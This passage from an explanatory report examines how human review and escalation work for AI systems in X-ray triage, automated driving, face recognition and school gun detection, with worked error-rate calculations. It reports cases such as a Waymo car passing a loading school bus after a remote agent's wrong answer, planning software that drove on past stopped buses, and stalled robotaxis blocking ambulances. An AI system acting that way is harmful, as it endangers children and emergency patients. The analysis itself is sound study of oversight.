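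The software clears an X-ray when its score for abnormality is very low. This is triage by disease risk, but it also works as a confidence threshold for the prediction "normal". Nash and colleagues cite studies with a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity between 28% and 67%. If 100 out of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal and the sensitivity were exactly 99%, the software would wrongly clear one abnormal X-ray and correctly clear between 252 and 603 normal ones.

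| Specificity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 252 | 1 | 747 |
| 67% | 603 | 1 | 396 |

The system would remove between a quarter and three-fifths of the reading work, and no radiologist would see the one abnormal X-ray it cleared. The selective risk would be 0.4% or 0.2%. This is lower than the 1% miss rate among abnormal X-rays because most X-rays are normal.

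These figures also depend on what counts as normal. One study that Nash and colleagues cite excluded X-rays with any chronic change or anatomical variation from its "normal" group and called those with minor findings "unremarkable". A broader definition of normal lets the software clear more X-rays, but some minor findings may matter for a particular patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan even after a truly normal X-ray, and software that analyses only the image can't take those symptoms into account.

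Nash and colleagues support cautious adoption. They propose that the referring doctor be able to request a radiologist's review, and that radiologists check a random sample of the cleared X-rays. At the error rates in the table, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two to four abnormal X-rays, so a small audit could easily miss a problem. Random checks would also keep radiologists in practice at recognising normal images, which they would otherwise rarely see.

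In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported its autonomous use. UK rules currently require a human to sign off every report, so hospitals there can't let the software clear X-rays alone. Even if the rules change, data protection law may give patients the right to opt out, and a radiologist would then have to read their X-rays.

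## How does escalation work in automated driving, where time is short?

A chest X-ray can stay in a queue until a radiologist is free, but a car keeps moving before a person takes over. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), it covers 300 metres during a ten-second handover.

Suppose a car is travelling at that speed when its network mistakes a crate 100 metres ahead for a shadow. Without braking, the car reaches the crate in 3.3 seconds. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in 56 metres, so the brakes have to come on within about 1.5 seconds. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over can't prevent the crash. An automatic safeguard, such as a radar that detects the crate independently of the camera, might prevent it.

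Human help is therefore useful mainly for problems that the system can detect well in advance, such as the end of a motorway, or that remain after the car has stopped, such as a closed road.

### Fallback, takeover and remote assistance

An automated car can respond to a problem by itself, hand control to a driver or request advice from someone elsewhere.

| Response | Who acts | Typical time | Suitable problem |
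|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | The driving system | Under a second to several seconds | Sudden obstacle, failed sensor |
| Driver takeover | The person in the driver's seat | Several seconds to 40 seconds | End of the motorway section |
| Remote assistance | An off-site person who gives advice | Seconds, or minutes in a queue | Closed road, broken traffic light |

The automatic fallback also has to work when the driver doesn't react and the remote assistant doesn't answer. The system then tries to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state for a vehicle that can't continue. Stopping is less safe in a motorway lane, where it may cause a collision, than at the kerb of a quiet street.

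### Handing control back to the driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive in place of the driver under limited conditions. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, says the first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, which made the system mainly a traffic-jam assistant. A later version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, those changes took effect in January 2023, along with provisions on the manoeuvre that brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

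When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. The text that MarkLines reproduces requires the car to immediately switch off any built-in display that the driver was using for other activities. If the driver doesn't respond appropriately, the system must be able to stop the car. Until the handover, it has to manage every situation, including its own failures, although the driver can override it at any time.

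A driver who was watching a film has to look up and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing before steering. This took up to 40 seconds in the simulator study mentioned earlier, though a driver may grip the wheel much sooner. A system that treats a hand on the wheel as a completed takeover could therefore give control to someone who doesn't yet understand the traffic.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance in 40 seconds |
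|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 667 m |
| 108 km/h | 300 m | 1,200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 1,444 m |

Raising the permitted speed from 60 to 130 km/h more than doubled the distance a car covers while the driver takes over. A digital map can warn of a motorway exit 1.4 kilometres ahead, but not of a crate that has just fallen off a lorry.

The regulation leaves such sudden events to the system. In the original text, which Lexploria reproduces, the minimum distance to the vehicle in front is the car's speed multiplied by a set time gap. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, a car at 60 km/h would stay at least 25 metres behind. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the system has to brake long before an inattentive driver could help.

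### What a remote assistant does

A driverless taxi has no one on board to hand control to, so it uses remote assistance. An off-site person gives advice, and the vehicle keeps control of its steering and braking. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use such staff. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

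In a typical request that Motional describes, a car meets unusual traffic controls near a passenger pick-up point, stops, and sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. Before moving, the car checks its surroundings again and stays put if something is in the way. Waymo describes one of its cars waiting to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

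Tesla and Waymo have tools that let remote staff move a car instead of only advising it. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At Waymo, a specially trained agent can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road. Waymo said in February 2026 that no one had used its tool outside training.

The companies say their vehicles remain safe if no one answers. Interiano (2026) tells Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A Motional car that remote staff can't help stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it.

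The letters also describe how the companies try to keep agents alert. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo measures the accuracy and speed of agents' answers. But none of the seven letters gives an error rate for the answers, which is needed to apply the cost rule and decide when a request is worthwhile.

### What triggers a request

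None of the companies publishes the exact rules or thresholds that trigger a request for help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says only that a car contacts an agent in ambiguous situations where more context may help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the cars rely on a low confidence score, an unusual pattern of features or a fixed list of situations.

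Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles were involved in about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. The percentages don't show how many requests its cars make in total, or what causes the other 94%.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. His office argues that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the number of requests is not very informative, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. This is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude requests the car resolved alone, and Waymo withheld it as confidential too.

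### How much does the connection delay matter?

Markey's office also collected figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. Average one-way latencies were roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. A dash marks a figure the office does not report.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
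| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional, vehicle to agent | 300 ms | – |
| Motional, agent to vehicle | 80 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph, a car travels almost 5 metres in that time, so a remote driver would always be reacting to an outdated picture. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard establishes what latency is dangerous for remote assistance, where the car does its own steering and braking.

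When a car asks a person for advice, the time they take to answer matters more than the signal delay. Waymo says its requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average. At 35 mph, a car would travel 78 metres in five seconds, compared with about 4 metres in the 250 milliseconds that a signal takes to reach the Philippines. Many requests come from stationary or very slow cars, which makes both delays less dangerous. The scene can still change before the answer arrives, so the car has to check the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment.

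### Do 70 agents mean that requests are rare?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. This ratio alone doesn't show that the cars rarely need help.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds and the agents are never idle. Each then gives two answers a minute, so 70 agents can give

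$$70 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 \times 7 \approx 1.4 \text{ million answers a week}$$

Waymo's vehicles drive just over four million miles a week, an average of about ten miles for each paid trip. The agents could therefore answer about one request every three miles, or three to four per ride.

This is an upper limit on how often the cars receive help, not an estimate. If agents were always busy, requests would queue and agents couldn't answer within seconds. The limit also depends on how long each answer takes, and Waymo says only that answers typically last seconds.

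| Time per answer | Miles per answer, agents always busy | Miles per answer, agents busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 38 |

If the agents were busy only 1% of the time and each answer took 30 seconds, the figure would be about 280 miles. So the same staff could be handling few requests or many.

Cars could also send far more requests than people answer. If they resolved 80% of their questions before an agent replied, there would be five requests for every answer, and the ceiling in the 30-second example would rise to about one request every 0.6 miles. On the other hand, some of the 70 agents respond to collisions or talk to the police, and some requests are only about whether the car is clean or occupied. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen over time, but it has not published the rate.

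### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, then passed it. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating and has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

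Three other vehicles drove past the bus while the Waymo car stood still. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, one more vehicle followed, and no one crashed.

Escalation made the outcome worse in this case. The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, but the agent's wrong answer sent it past the bus. The day was clear and dry, and answering the question did not take unusual expertise. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Markey's office criticises Waymo for employing agents who don't need a US driving licence.

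Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, as Waymo's did with the cyclist. Checking an answer is much harder when the car sent the question because its own information was unclear. In Austin, the car probably had little basis for rejecting the answer "No".

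One possible mistake was also much more serious than the other. Waiting another minute would have delayed an empty car, while driving on could have killed a child. A stricter system might require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each were wrong on 1% of such questions and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one question in 10,000. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because both agents would see the same video and could misread it in the same way.

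### The recall and the new federal query

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, but for a different fault, according to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). A car could stop for a bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. A monitor that checks only image recognition could miss this fault, because the network may have recognised the bus correctly and the error may have arisen later, in the planning software.

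Waymo reported completing a software update by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to suspend service while pupils were getting on and off buses, but said the company refused.

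In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA will assess whether the recall update was adequate, because most of the reported school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update everywhere. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) says the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

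Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because citations cover only the violations that a camera or police officer catches, and schools close for part of that period. The January incident also shows that even a perfect software update would not be enough, because a car that stops correctly can still drive on if an agent gives it a wrong answer.

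### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo confirms that a surge in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

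Waymo says it introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. This suggests that a fixed rule for a type of situation triggered at least some of the requests, though the network's confidence may also have played a part. A fixed rule is risky in a power failure because the same situation arises at hundreds of junctions at once.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo states that 829 of its vehicles operated in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It also states that cars with a request wait until an agent has dealt with it. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure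 most likely counts stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. That would be almost two stops per vehicle on average.

If all 829 cars had requested help at once, and 70 agents had been free to answer and taken 30 seconds per request, the last car would have waited about six minutes. The cars did not all ask at once, but the same agents also serve Waymo's other cities, so not all of them could work on San Francisco. Cars stuck behind other waiting cars would have made the delays longer.

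Loss of mobile service may also have contributed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, and that most then pulled over. Waymo doesn't mention this in its published account and consistently blames the surge of requests, an explanation that fits the reports of cars waiting for answers at junctions.

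The delays affected people outside the cars. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At a conference with the state regulator in January, Waymo had referred to a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

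### Fewer requests or more staff

Waymo has since changed its software so that the company can tell its whole fleet about a regional power failure, and cars that meet dark traffic lights then don't need to contact an agent. In threshold terms, this raises coverage when reviewers are busiest. It should prevent a similar queue, but no person will catch a car's mistake at a dark junction. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage alone, although Waymo has not said how many involved an agent's confirmation.

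The alternative is to keep the number of requests within what staff can handle. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, calls in more staff or reduces the number of robotaxis available. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that federal rules should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

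Where a car should wait for help is a separate question from how many staff are available. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit, so that not every stop qualifies. Under the automation levels set by the standards body SAE International, a level 4 car, as Waymo classifies its own, must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith suggests that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not.

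Stalled cars have continued to cause problems in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo vehicles during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to connect emergency workers with a human operator within 30 seconds.

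## How does human review work in face recognition and weapon detection?

Face recognition and weapon detection systems alert a human reviewer when they detect a wanted person or a gun, whereas a driverless car requests help when its software can't settle a question. The surveillance systems handle every "no match" result themselves, so reviewers can reject false alarms but never see the misses. If a system fails to recognise a wanted man, no one receives an alert, and better reviewers can't reduce such errors.

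Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and ten of them are on a police watchlist. The table compares two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-match rate per passer-by | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Share of wanted people detected | 80% | 70% |
| False alerts | 50 | 5 |
| True alerts | 8 | 7 |
| Wanted people missed | 2 | 3 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 58% |

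Even a false-match rate of one in a thousand makes most alerts wrong, because almost nobody who passes is on the list. The stricter threshold spares 45 people a false alert but misses one more wanted person. That is probably a good trade if the list contains shoplifters, but it is much harder to justify if the list contains people planning an attack.

### How the system compares two faces

The X-ray network chose between fixed classes, but a face-recognition network doesn't have a class for each person, because watchlists change from day to day. Instead, it converts each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The network can then compare the faces of people who were not in its training set.

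A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.90, only the first pair matches.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that similarity scores can't be read as probabilities, so a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the photographs show the same person. In the invented crowd, only 14% of alerts at the looser threshold are correct, even if every score the officer sees is above 0.90.

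The length of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. Most systems compare a passer-by with every person on the list, as NIST explains, and a single false match is enough to trigger an alert. If each comparison has a false-match probability $f$ and the list has $N$ people, the probability of a false alert is

$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

This assumes that the comparisons are independent. With $f$ at one in ten million and 10,000 people on the list, the false alert rate is about 0.1%, the looser rate in the table. Cutting the list to 1,000 people lowers it to 0.01%, the stricter rate, without making the people still on the list any harder to detect. A police force that adds minor suspects to its watchlist therefore raises the chance of a false alert for everyone who walks past.

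The best face-recognition algorithms can search very large collections. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced that it ranked first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, including one with 12 million identities. Keeping false alerts to 0.1% of searches in a collection that size would require a false-match rate of about one in 12 billion comparisons. The company also says it has cut its identification errors on visa and border images by more than 40% since 2025, which is hard to interpret without the starting error rate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that misses depend strongly on image quality, so street cameras are a harder test because passers-by don't pose.

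### What police forces report

London's Metropolitan Police is one of the main users of live facial recognition. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), its watchlist contains images of about 17,000 people, mostly custody photographs. When the system finds a possible match, it alerts an officer in a control van, and officers on the street then decide whether to approach the person.

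BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time. If the watchlist averaged 17,000 people, the system made roughly 50 billion comparisons, or about five billion per false alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in calendar year 2025.

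Other police forces have published comparable counts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports the figures for Western Australia. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* gives those for British Transport Police, and its *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* gives those for Greater Manchester.

| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
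|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Over 3,000,000 | – | 10 | 300,000 |
| Western Australia | Over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 113,000 |
| Greater Manchester | Over 1,000,000 | – | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |

All four did far better than the invented system. However, the error rates look very different when calculated per alert instead of per face scanned. Western Australia Police publish an incorrect-alert rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned, but eight of their 209 alerts were wrong, which is 3.8%. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the second figure. British Transport Police had one of the lowest false-alert rates per face, yet its only alert was wrong. The six-month trial cost more than £320,000, and no alert led to an arrest.

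None of these counts includes misses. A force could reach zero false alerts by setting the threshold so high that the system never found anyone. To estimate the share of wanted people the system detects, a force has to put volunteers' photographs on the list and send the volunteers past the cameras.

### Why false alerts fall unevenly

At a single threshold, false-match rates can differ between demographic groups. In tests published in 2019, NIST found that false positives in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The most accurate algorithms now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, but police don't always use them. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition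 guardrails and oversight* reports that in tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, algorithms from NEC and Idemia had strong results, but an older one from Cognitec showed disproportionate differences between groups.

A group whose false-match rate is ten times everyone else's can receive most of the false alerts even if it is a minority of the crowd. If it makes up 20% of passers-by, it receives 71% of the false alerts, or about 36 of the 50 in the invented case.

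Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. How unusual that is depends on who walked past the cameras. If the system treated everyone alike and 30% of passers-by were Black, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 600 times. If half were Black, it would occur about once in 18. A watchlist with many young Black men would also give the system more chances to wrongly match a young Black passer-by. Ten alerts are too few to separate these explanations, but the pattern is a reason to test directly whether the system treats Black people differently.

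### How well people compare unfamiliar faces

People may overestimate how well they can match strangers' faces because they easily recognise friends, even in poor photographs. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students, and those with long experience did no better than new recruits, although some officers were very good.

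If that 14% applies to the invented crowd and officers confirm every true match, then at the looser threshold they confirm seven of the 50 false alerts and all eight true ones, so almost half of the confirmed matches are wrong. At the stricter threshold, they confirm seven true matches and, on average, fewer than one false alert. In this example, the reviewers' skill can't make up for the extra false alerts that the looser threshold lets through.

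Searching for an unknown suspect is harder still. In a retrospective search, software compares a face from a crime scene with a database and returns a list of the most similar people. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people review such lists, using a passport database. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

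Reviewing the list is difficult because the software chooses faces that resemble the culprit's. If he isn't in the database, the search can still return his closest lookalikes, and the reviewer has to tell them apart from him. A better algorithm may make this harder, because the wrong faces it returns look more like his. The reviewer's "yes" is also weak confirmation, since it relies on the same resemblance that put the face on the list.

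Some people are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the Met's unit of "super-recognisers", argues in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) that the force neglects them in favour of software. He obtained figures showing that the Met identified 10,431 suspects from images in a year, only 2,126 of them with software. People identified the rest, but the figures don't show how often either method named the wrong person.

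Training could help, but the Met does not officially record who has completed its live facial recognition training and does not refresh that training, according to an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Biometric Update describes the audit in *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

### When police arrest the wrong person

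By April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States in which police had relied on a false face recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine as of March. Both counts include only documented cases, so the true number may be higher.

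One of the 14 was Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on a warrant from Maryland. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail before the case collapsed. In Detroit, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. An officer who compared only the faces could have missed this, but comparing the whole video with Woodruff in person would have given police a reason not to arrest her.

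In Britain, police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He says he has never visited the city.

These arrests followed retrospective searches, where a match may lead to a warrant and the person may have no chance to explain until after the arrest. After a live alert, an officer who stops someone in the street can ask for a name and documents within minutes, though documents don't always settle the matter quickly. South West Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson, a Londoner, for 30 minutes after a false live alert and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

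Many police forces already tell officers to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence, but some officers do not. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to police who treated search results as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States. In Britain, the police inspectorate found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting. About a third of officers wrongly believed that a match counts as evidence of identification, or were unsure, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

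A 2024 legal settlement set a firmer rule in Detroit, where police must now have independent evidence beyond the software's lead before they seek a warrant. The department made 100 face-recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of those nine produced a lead. The settlement almost certainly reduced the risk of another wrongful arrest, partly because police now rarely use the software.

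Evidence used to confirm a face match has to be independent of that match. If police put the software's candidate in a set of photographs and a witness picks him out, the witness may be responding to the same resemblance the software found. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* suggests checking for this by setting aside the software's match and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime.

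### Two reviewers instead of one

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing them with a database. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover gun detection or systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

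If two reviewers each wrongly confirmed 14% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm about 2%. Of the 50 false alerts in the invented crowd, about one would be confirmed, instead of seven with a single reviewer. But requiring two confirmations also loses true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of these, the pair would confirm only 81%. In practice, the reduction in false alerts would be smaller because the reviewers would share some mistakes, as would two remote agents watching the same video of a school bus. Reviewing separately therefore matters, since a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

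The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers many of the main users. A shopping centre would have to follow the rule in cases where a police force might not.

The requirement is not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to remote biometric identification. Britain is outside the EU, so the rule won't bind the Met. The British government plans its own law and a regulator with the power to pause deployments.

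### How a cancelled alert brought armed police to a school

Like face recognition, gun-detection software sends people only its positive results. Baltimore County in Maryland uses Omnilert, which analyses video from existing school cameras. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes two stages of review. The company's monitoring staff check objects that pass a set threshold and forward the doubtful ones to the school district, whose safety staff decide whether to involve the police.

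Maryland's inspector general for education found that the monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects worth checking, rather than plain mistakes. Still, the district's reviewers very rarely see a real threat, which tends to make people miss one when it appears.

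On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, 16, while he was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
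| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Reviewers had therefore cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before police arrived, but the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. According to the students' legal complaint, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends.

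The principal had also missed the cancellation. According to the inspector general's findings, reported in The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal reported learning of the cancellation only after speaking with the police. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, however, the students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation. A court has yet to decide which account is correct.

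The human reviewers correctly dismissed the alert within two minutes, but their decision was not passed on effectively. The alert included a picture and a video, while the cancellation was a text message that someone zooming in on a phone could miss. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. If each had a 2% chance of missing the cancellation, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of the fifteen still thought the threat was real.

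Software had flagged a possible gun, and three people had decided there was none. But the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which didn't mention that the alert came from software or that it had been cancelled. The complaint says the officers had Allen's picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns.

The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, viewing them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district now tells administrators to contact its safety or schools director directly if they have concerns. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. A stronger safeguard would therefore be to show "cancelled" across the image and have police dispatchers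 confirm an alert's status before sending anyone.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He also asks whether the principal would have reported four white boys, a question investigators can't answer by examining the software.

### A gun that produced no alert

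In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. The school also used Omnilert, but the system did not flag his handgun. In Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, Omnilert's chief executive says that the gun was not visible to the cameras and that the software had not failed to recognise it.

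Whether the camera or the network missed the gun, the safety staff had no alert to review. A student who survived the attack is suing Omnilert for allegedly failing to disclose such limits. In his complaint, quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, he says the company's website now describes human verification as a way to "reduce false alerts". That description is accurate, because reviewers in this design can reject false alerts but can't catch a gun that triggered no alert.

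### How much can review justify?

Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This fits the cost rule, under which the threshold should be low when a miss is terrible and a review takes little effort. But the rule must also count the chance that a false alert leads to an armed response by mistake. The students' lawyer claims that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. If that is right and one in 1,000 ends as the Kenwood alert did, the county would have about two such confrontations in a 180-day school year. The students want a court to stop the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures to verify alerts and communicate cancellations, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

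The police case for review is strongest for live facial recognition. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on it, says no false alert has ever led to an arrest. This is evidence that officers catch the system's mistakes before arresting someone, but it doesn't cover stops. Officers did not stop four of the ten people in the latest annual figures, which suggests that they stopped the other six. Thompson's 30 minutes with the police would not count as an arrest either.

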